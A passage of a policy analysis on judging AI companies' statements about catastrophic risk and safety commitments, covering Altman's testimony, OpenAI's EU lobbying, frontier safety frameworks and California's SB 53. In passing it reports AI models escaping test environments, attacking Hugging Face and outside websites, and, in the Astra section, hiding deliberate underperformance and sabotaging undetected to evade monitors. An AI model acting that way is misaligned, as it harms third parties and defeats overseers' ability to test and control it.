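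He probably chose milder words for the Senate rather than trying to keep this fear secret. Six days later, he and two co-founders published a post on OpenAI's website, "Governance of superintelligence", that raised the possibility of existential risk. By the end of the month, he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Still, he gave the senators a vaguer answer under oath than he gave the public.

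Altman's policy preference changed much more than his stated belief. A license is a form of prior approval, so his support for licensing in 2023 conflicts with his opposition to prior approval in 2025. The third step of the procedure identifies several possible reasons for the change. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model in January 2025, which made it easier to argue that the United States would lose its lead if approval were slow. A new president had also taken office and revoked Executive Order 14110, and the chairman of the committee that heard Altman in 2025 opposed prior approval. Altman may have been persuaded by the argument about losing the lead or have adapted to the new president and the chairman, and the dates alone can't show which.

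In 2026 Altman moved partway back toward his earlier position. On July 29 he told reporters that he supported federal legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). In posts on September 14, described in Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he went further and welcomed a federal framework for frontier AI. By then there was new evidence, because OpenAI's own models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. But he did not call for licensing again, and he added that OpenAI would start work without waiting for legislation.

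Critics ask why anyone would build what Altman has called the greatest threat to humanity. One possible answer is in an email he sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This fits his essay from the same year, and it explains how someone frightened of AI could found an AI company. But Musk was a possible backer, so even in this email Altman was writing to someone he wanted to win over.

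An OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A long pause would be stronger evidence than the earlier act, because it would be expensive and few companies would spend that much to support a belief they did not hold. An official could ask for records of computing use to find out how long the pause lasted.

Altman has described advanced AI as extremely dangerous since before he had an AI company to promote, though he has softened the description for some audiences. An investigator can't tell from these statements what he believed on the day of the 2023 hearing, or how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Someone would have needed to ask him then to estimate the probability.

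### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

In June 2023, Altman was touring the world and calling for global regulation of AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) then published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter rules. Many readers took this as proof of hypocrisy, and the procedure helps show how far they were right.

The dates weaken the charge somewhat, because OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page white paper that September, eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The AI Act would place strict duties, such as transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not be classed as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded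 that customers could use it in high-risk ways.

That claim is about an early model and a legal category. A person could hold it and also believe that a future superhuman system might end humanity. Altman's proposal to the Senate covered only systems above a high capability threshold, which GPT-3 would almost certainly not have reached.

The documents look worse for OpenAI on the question of which policies it wanted. The company asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work. It also sought exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and imposed fewer duties on makers of what it called foundation models. Sarah Chander of the group European Digital Rights told Perrigo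 that OpenAI "got what they asked for."

Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights organization Access Now, said that OpenAI had described its safety measures to officials at length and called them industry-leading, but resisted when lawmakers proposed making such measures a legal minimum. OpenAI answered that it had written the paper at policymakers' request, that the draft law had since changed a lot, and that it supported the law's goal.

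In March 2023, OpenAI staff told the Commission that they could adjust a model's instructions so that it would refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. This was true, but researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals in ChatGPT with certain prompts. The parts of the official meeting record that Perrigo quotes don't show whether the staff mentioned this. Officials who hear such a claim should always ask how often the refusals fail.

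A company can sincerely favor regulation in general and still oppose most of the specific rules that would bind it now, so the lobbying doesn't show that Altman lied about his fears. Officials should therefore give little weight to a company's general support for regulation, and ask which existing bill it would accept as written.

### The charge that developers understate the risk

As Section 2 explained, a company may understate a danger because admitting it could mean paying for safeguards or delaying a product. Its lawyers may also worry that the admission will help plaintiffs later. And an executive may avoid talking about extinction for fear of seeming unreasonable to the officials whose trust the company needs.

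Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, argued in an October 2023 essay, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", that many people who work on AI safety disguise how dangerous they think the race to build advanced AI is. They wrote that these people, including some at the leading laboratories, excuse this as strategy, and that the strategy also defeats its own purpose. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, but each tells a senator only that "there are some long-term risks". The senator will reasonably conclude that all ten consider the danger remote, and an eleventh expert who says 20 percent will look like an extremist.

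Some readers replied that leaving something out is not lying. In *on lies and liars*, one of the two authors called this reply disappointing. One critic had argued that because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, the two must be different. That may be right about the word "lie", but a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth has promised more than to avoid lies.

The executives may be less worried than Leahy and Alfour, in which case their mild statements are accurate. This probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it, because any legislator would want to know if an executive saw even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

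The charge that executives hide their fears to seem reasonable also fits 2023 better than late 2026. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both warned at the United Nations that AI could outpace human control (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026). They would hardly have done so there if they were hiding such fears.

### The charge that developers overstate the risk

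The opposite accusation has become more common as the warnings have become louder. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules written that suit one company and burden its smaller competitors. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported California's disclosure law, which spares companies with annual revenue under $500 million. He added that Anthropic sells its models to many start-ups, so it would gain nothing by harming them.

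A competitor went further in September 2026. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, a European company valued at $2 billion, which sells AI systems that customers own and control. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology has plateaued and that the laboratories themselves train the frightening behavior into their models. He said the talk of doom supports their valuations before they sell shares to the public and gives them time to build products that match the hype. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears are real and come from private tests on models Sharka has never seen.

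Sharka's claim about a plateau is wrong, since OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem that same month. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the laboratories' agents had escaped their training environments and hacked outside websites, which counts against his claim that AI systems only do what people tell them to do. His claim about motive is harder to dismiss, although he has a product to sell too.

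The same story describes what the companies might gain. Both expect to list their shares while investors are nervous, and a reputation for caution could attract buyers. They may also get to write the safety rules they will later have to follow. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

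A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check its statements, but it is not evidence that they are exaggerated. If a company understates the risk, its internal estimates should be more alarming than its testimony, whereas if it overstates the risk, they should be less alarming and staff should be planning as if the danger were small. An agency with the power to demand documents could compare the company's internal estimates and plans with its testimony. It could also ask to see the private tests that OpenAI and Anthropic say their fears are based on.

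Prospectus warnings and contingency plans deserve less weight as evidence of a company's beliefs than they usually get. Lawyers write prospectus warnings, such as Anthropic's, knowing that investors sue over risks a company left out and rarely over risks it listed. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. These preparations suggest that the executives take the risk seriously, but a prudent company also plans for events it thinks unlikely, and OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable.

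### What officials reward

Officials influence what companies tell them by showing which views they welcome. The fall of 2026 is an unusually clear example because the US president's attitude changed several times within ten weeks.

On September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Two days later President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He also boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). By then the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's models. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, found that Trump was building on a view already popular among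 his Silicon Valley allies, that someone had manufactured the panic.

By September 29 the president was friendlier. Outside the White House with AI executives, he praised their voluntary safety agreement as "a form of protection" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He said the same day that the companies would "have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Then on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

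An executive who wanted to please the president would have learned to say that the risks were real but manageable, and to offer promises as a substitute for laws.

No leading developer publicly withdrew its warnings in response to the "hoax" posts. Altman and Amodei repeated theirs at the United Nations nine days later. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm, but he had already called the risks overblown. Altman came closest to a shift in an interview in early October, when he stressed the benefits of AI and his differences with Anthropic, but he still ruled out accepting a serious loss of control. Signing the September 29 agreement was not a retreat either, since a company can make a voluntary promise and still want a law. Altman's two-year move away from licensing, from 2023 to 2025, is a better example of a change that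 may have followed politics.

Companies also have less visible ways to please a U.S. president. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift was personal and isn't conclusive evidence of Brockman's view of AI risk, but anyone comparing OpenAI's statements with its leaders' conduct should include it.

Official pressure affects how much a statement reveals. Suppose that half of all AI executives are privately very worried about catastrophe, and that some executives in each half warn the public. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented, and the others are calculated from them.

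| Situation | Worried executives who warn | Unworried executives who warn | Share of warnings that are sincere | Share of silent executives who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials welcome warnings | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Officials punish warnings | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Officials punish warnings, but investors and voters reward them | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |

When officials punish warnings, they hear fewer of them and learn less from silence. The warnings they do hear are more believable, because hardly anyone would risk punishment just for show. The third row is probably closest to the situation in September 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so a warning that annoyed the president could still please a large part of the public.

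An agency that wants to know what developers believe should therefore avoid showing which answer it prefers. Career staff who ask the same written questions every year can do this more easily than a president who shares opinions on social media.

### When tact becomes deception

People who soften their views for officials usually defend it as tact. A scientist who starts by warning about extinction may not get a second meeting. Talking about cyberattacks instead may get a safety law passed that reduces both dangers. Every advocate chooses which true arguments to make, and legislators know this. On this view, a developer doesn't deceive a senator by talking about cyberattacks and leaving out its worst fear.

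Leahy and Alfour think this excuse is far too generous. A definition by the researchers Huppert and Levine, quoted by Chicago Booth, supports them. It counts any communication that "fosters false beliefs in others" as dishonest, including lying, intentional misleading and dodging questions. Under this definition, a speaker who says only true things is still dishonest if the listener ends up believing something false as a result.

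The definition is close to the one for misrepresentation in section 1, but it seems too strict for someone who only chooses a topic. A lobbyist who asks for an hour to discuss electricity prices has not misled anyone about biological weapons. Whether the official has asked about the developer's worries matters most. A developer with no duty to speak may choose its subject until then. Once asked, the official will take whatever the developer says next as the answer, so a developer who offers a smaller worry in place of the real one is using that trust to mislead. A developer can honestly reply, "I would rather not answer that in public," which also lets the official know to ask again in private.

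Altman's first answer in 2023 falls just on the wrong side of this line. The senator had guessed wrongly at what the 2015 sentence meant, and Altman let the guess stand until another witness objected. His second answer was vague but closer to the truth.

Developers also have a weaker excuse than other advocates for softening warnings out of tact. A senator can check an academic's warning with another academic who knows the same literature, but may have nobody except the developer to ask about its model. They also have less reason to fear that blunt warnings will lose them access to officials, since a large AI company will get a meeting whatever it said at the last one.

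To judge whether a statement is misleading, it helps to ask whether the speaker would mind if two audiences compared what they had heard. A company that gives senators a short version of what it tells its board should not mind. A company that tells its board a catastrophe is fairly likely but tells senators the risk is speculative would mind very much, and it has been misleading even if it can defend each statement separately.

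Officials can make it harder to give a tactful, vague answer by asking narrower questions. Instead of "Are you worried about AI?", they can ask how likely the company thinks a specified catastrophe is by a specified year, what the main evidence for that estimate is, who in the company disagrees with it, and what finding would change it. The answers may still be insincere, but they are dated and specific, so officials can compare them with next year's answers, and with the company's internal documents if those ever come out.

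## Judging statements about safety practices

Claims about safety practices are easier to judge than claims about beliefs, as long as the company was specific about what it would do. A company that claims to test every model for biological risk either runs those tests or doesn't, whatever its executives believe about the danger. Most claims about practices are in safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anyone can check some of these claims online.

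### The test

1. Quote the commitment word for word. Paraphrases tend to drop qualifiers such as "where appropriate", which often decide the case.
2. Fix its date and version. Find the text that was in force when the company released the model, and save a copy. If the company has more than one policy, find out which one the law binds it to.
3. List the act that the commitment requires: who must do what, by when, and whether in public.
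4. Look for the act in the release documents, meaning the system card, its change log and any separate reports.
5. Ask the company where it recorded the act. "Do you comply?" is a poor question, because the company can answer yes without mentioning the act at all.
6. Classify the commitment as kept, broken, unverifiable or withdrawn.

A commitment is broken if the company did something the wording rules out or failed to do something it clearly required. It is unverifiable if outsiders could not observe the promised act, or if the wording is too vague to tell what would count as keeping it. It is withdrawn if the company dropped it before it applied, but a commitment dropped after the company missed it still counts as broken.

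A company can break a promise without having misrepresented anything, because it may have meant to keep the promise when it made it. If a company wrote "we will publish our test results" and never did, that may have been an honest plan, but if it wrote "we publish our test results" while publishing none, the statement was false.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under California's law. The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, described the framework as promising each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit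 that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI actually commits to less. It writes that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It defines three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where it defines none and calls its approach exploratory. It also says that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it doesn't say outright that it will publish the tier itself.

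The timing is fairly clear, because all three releases came after May. The framework covers models deployed outside the company, so it covers the preview, which went to outside partners. That is true even if OpenAI argues that the preview was not a launch because, at the government's request, it went only to a small group of trusted partners.

On a fair reading, OpenAI had to assess each model for at least cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, and publish details at launch. It published ratings, but under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which has different categories and uses the ratings "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. The table compares the newer framework with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

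| Category | Tiers defined | What OpenAI published about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | A rating of Critical, described in terms close to those of tier 3 | Kept in substance |
| CBRN | Three | A rating of High for biological and chemical risk | Mostly kept |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier | Unverifiable, as the promise is too loose |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Many relevant test results, but no tier | Unverifiable |

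Forlini therefore goes too far in reporting that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories. OpenAI writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, so a reader can work out that it belongs in the top tier for cyber offense.

Nobody can do the same for loss of control. A tier 2 model does the work of a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", even by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model hid that it was deliberately underperforming on tests, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. That is close to tier 2, but the sabotage did not reliably evade detection. The card also gives evidence against tier 2, including that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.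 If OpenAI had published a tier, officials would know how it weighed this evidence.

Forlini quotes OpenAI as "confident" that it complied with the law. OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulations. These statements do not address the allegation. An official should ask which loss-of-control tier OpenAI gave Astra, when, and in which document. If the answer is in an internal report, OpenAI did the assessment and the dispute is only about how much it had to publish. If OpenAI never assigned a tier, it would have to explain why doing so was not "appropriate and practicable" two months after its own models broke out of a test environment.

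OpenAI has not changed its approach since. By September 29 it had logged six changes to the Astra card, none of which added a tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts capabilities into the three categories of the Preparedness Framework. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI that month, but the suit was over the attack on Hugging Face.

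The Midas Project appears to be right that the tiers are missing. Whether their absence breaks the law is much less certain and depends mainly on how a court would read "where appropriate and practicable".

### A clarification on release day

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it High for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It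 had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's side. According to Gallagher, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the promise is nearly impossible to verify, because the safeguards depend on an ability that the company can't measure well. OpenAI describes a better approach in the framework it published three months later, where it writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it had applied that rule to autonomy in February, it would probably have had to add the safeguards.

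The timing also counts against OpenAI. If a company waits until the day an unclear rule would first apply to explain it, and the explanation excuses the company, outsiders can't tell the explanation from a change of policy. A company that explains the rule months before it matters deserves some trust.

The Midas Project interprets the commitment as broken, while OpenAI interprets it as not applying. There is no public sign that the state acted on the allegation or that anyone settled who was right. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

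### What counts as a release

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new public release. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report. Google said the release was experimental. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report at the end of April.

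That August, in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

The 2023 promise made no exception for experimental releases, so that part of Google's defense is weak. If the public can use a model, the risks are the same whatever the company calls it. But the promise also set no deadline, and Google did publish a report, so a strict reader would have to classify the commitment as kept, though several weeks late. A report that arrives after the release can't help an official decide whether to object to the release.

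A second dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update.

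Google's two answers don't contradict each other, but Google said only in the second that it had done what the framework required. Google did not publish those evaluations with the update, so outsiders can't verify that it kept its commitment to run them. An official could settle the matter by asking Google for the dated results and the name of the model it tested.

### Scoring sixteen companies

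Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test on a larger scale in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, and labeling AI-generated content.

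OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

These scores measure only the public evidence of what the companies did. The companies had promised to invest in security for their model weights but not to describe it, and a detailed description could help a thief. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. Under the test above, most of those zeros mean that the promise is "unverifiable" rather than "broken".

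Conversely, a company that publishes a lot will score well even if some of what it publishes is wrong, because the rubric relies on the companies' own statements. OpenAI's first place shows that it disclosed more than its competitors in 2025, but it is little help in judging whether the Midas Project was right about OpenAI in 2026.

The scores are more useful for choosing what to ask. A government that wants to know about weight security will learn almost nothing from published documents, so it has to ask the companies directly or send someone to look.

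### Promises too vague to break

A company can avoid making false statements by promising very little, as OpenAI's framework does in several places. The company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would keep its word even if it never consulted one. It won't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't quantify those levels. Its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider who disagreed could not show that OpenAI had departed from the framework.

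This problem is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well their frameworks define the level of risk they will tolerate, and every company scored below 25 percent. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

The companies have reasonable grounds for leaving some decisions to their experts. Tests go out of date quickly, and a framework that named exact scores might soon require pointless work or miss a new danger. Some judgment is also unavoidable when the evidence conflicts, as it did for Astra. But a company that relies on its experts' judgment can still promise to publish, on the day of release, what they decided and why.

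In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days, and to review the framework at least once every 12 months. An official can check the first promise with a calendar and a saved copy of the old version.

xAI shows what happens when a company commits itself to a number. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, this commitment was broken, and it took outsiders only a comparison of two numbers to make the case.

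xAI later released another model that scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. That may be a real improvement. But the developer ran the test itself and had a strong reason to want a score below 50, so a regulator should ask how many times it ran the test and whether it reported every result.

A clear promise exposes a company to criticism that a vague one would not. If officials respond only to provable violations, companies will learn to make vague promises. Officials could reduce this incentive by treating an unmeasurable promise as no promise when they decide how closely to watch a developer.

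### Loosening a promise before it binds

A company can also change its framework before a promise comes due. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework and dropped persuasion as a risk category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly and quoted the company's explanation, in which OpenAI began by saying that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

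A related risk returned in 2026 as "harmful manipulation" because the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to assess it. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has defined no tiers for this category, so officials have no threshold to check. The company argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before it. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which are easier to detect from the accounts that run them than by testing a model.

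Anthropic's case has attracted more attention because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been stricter. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to apply specified safeguards to any model that reached certain capabilities, or else to pause. Just before California's law took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic said the older policy would remain its voluntary one and could go beyond the law's requirements. In February 2026, it released a third version of that policy without the commitment to pause.

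Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

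This is the problem from section 2, but here a company's own policy creates it instead of a law. Dropping the promise to pause makes the company's reports more believable, because the company now has less to lose from an alarming result. It also removes the protection the promise gave everyone else. Gallagher considers this the most important of the failures, since a law that only makes companies follow their own rules can't stop them from weakening those rules first.

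Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave its reasons, so it withdrew the old commitment rather than breaking it. This is much better for a government than a company quietly neglecting its commitment, since officials at least know they can no longer rely on the promise. Not every company makes its policy changes easy to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

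An official who finds a revision should compare its date with the date of the company's next release. If the new version appeared shortly before a model that might have failed under the old rules, the official can ask how that model would have scored under them. The official can also search the company's testimony, lobbying letters and sales material for the earlier promise. A company may lawfully stop promising to pause, but it is making a false statement if it keeps telling legislators that it would pause.

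## Writing the duty to disclose and the ban on false statements

A company that has dropped its promise to pause but keeps repeating it to legislators may be breaking California law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and forbids false statements about those practices. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

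New York's law was originally quite different from California's SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes how New York amended its law between January and March 2026 to align it with SB 53. Illinois copied much of the same text, so a weak clause in SB 53 tends to appear in all three laws.

### Which developers to cover

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Other frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

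A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales yet could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a risk assessment. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

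New York's first version instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This spending test would cover the rich start-up, and a drafter could apply it alongside the revenue test.

### What the developer must publish

A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the ten topics the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models the company uses internally.

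The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A trade association executive quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) called the bill "untethered to measurable standards" and its disclosure mandates vague. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the choice, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both have a point, since fixed standards would go out of date, but without any, a developer can meet the law by promising very little, as section 4 showed.

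California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified text of the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company can describe its approach in general terms, but a detailed account of how it handles something must say what it does. New York's wording is therefore better for catching false statements, because it makes companies give more statements that can be false.

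A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could loosen a promise, release a model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. A drafter could prevent this by requiring publication before the developer releases anything under the new version.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model no later than the day they release it. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. This deadline would have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released weeks before its report. Google could not have avoided the deadline by calling the model experimental, since the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

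Three gaps remain:

- Sharing a model with outsiders is not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could describe a limited preview this way, and OpenAI might do so for its preview of GPT-5.6.
- An updated model needs a new report only if the update is substantial, and the developer's own framework explains how the developer decides that.
- The report covers the assessments that the developer made under its framework. If the framework calls for no demanding test, there is no result to summarize.

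The last gap lets a developer avoid having to disclose bad results by not running the tests that might produce them. In the example from section 1, a developer that ran both rounds of testing must summarize both, and a summary that gave only the 5 would be misleading. But a developer that ran only the easy round can comply by reporting the 5.

### What goes to the state in confidence

A developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule, which is a sensible precaution because a lot can change inside a laboratory in three months.

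Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Legislators made them confidential to meet opponents' concerns, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing. The law also exempts them from public-records requests. A good argument for confidentiality is that in Ding's model (section 2), confidential warnings reduced risk more than public ones because rivals were less likely to speed up. But the state has to check the summaries because customers and journalists can't see them.

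California makes that harder than necessary. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false internal-use summary, but the summaries go to an emergency-management office. The law authorizes the office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other agencies, but doesn't mention these summaries. The office may be able to share them under its general powers, but a drafter should authorize this explicitly. The Assembly's copy of the New York amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows the state's new AI office to share the summaries and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

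### Which statements the ban covers

Section 22757.12(e) of California's code bans frontier developers of any size from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks their models pose, or about how they manage those risks. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

The bans cover statements to any audience, whether in a Senate hearing, a system card, a lobbying letter or a podcast, which makes them broader than most of the older laws described below. The word "misleading" extends them to true but misleading statements such as "the model completed 5 of 100 tasks".

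The subject matter is narrower, because the ban covers a statement only if it concerns the company's own frontier models and a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Most of Altman's remarks in section 3 were about AI in general and would probably fall outside the ban. A lie about a hazard that could kill 30 people, or about the company's plans for its next training run, would probably fall outside it too, unless the lie also bore on catastrophic risk. The ban also doesn't apply to a company that says nothing, though that company may have broken the duty to publish.

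Under the second ban, a large developer may break the law twice if it violates its framework and then falsely denies doing so, because the denial is itself a statement about compliance. OpenAI took this risk over the missing risk tiers when it said it was confident that it had complied, although the ambiguity of its framework would help it argue that the denial was reasonable.

The first ban binds every frontier developer, but the penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to "a large frontier developer". A company with revenue of $400 million that lies about a weapons test therefore violates SB 53 but owes no penalty under it. New York's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, as does the one in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version sent from one chamber to the other.

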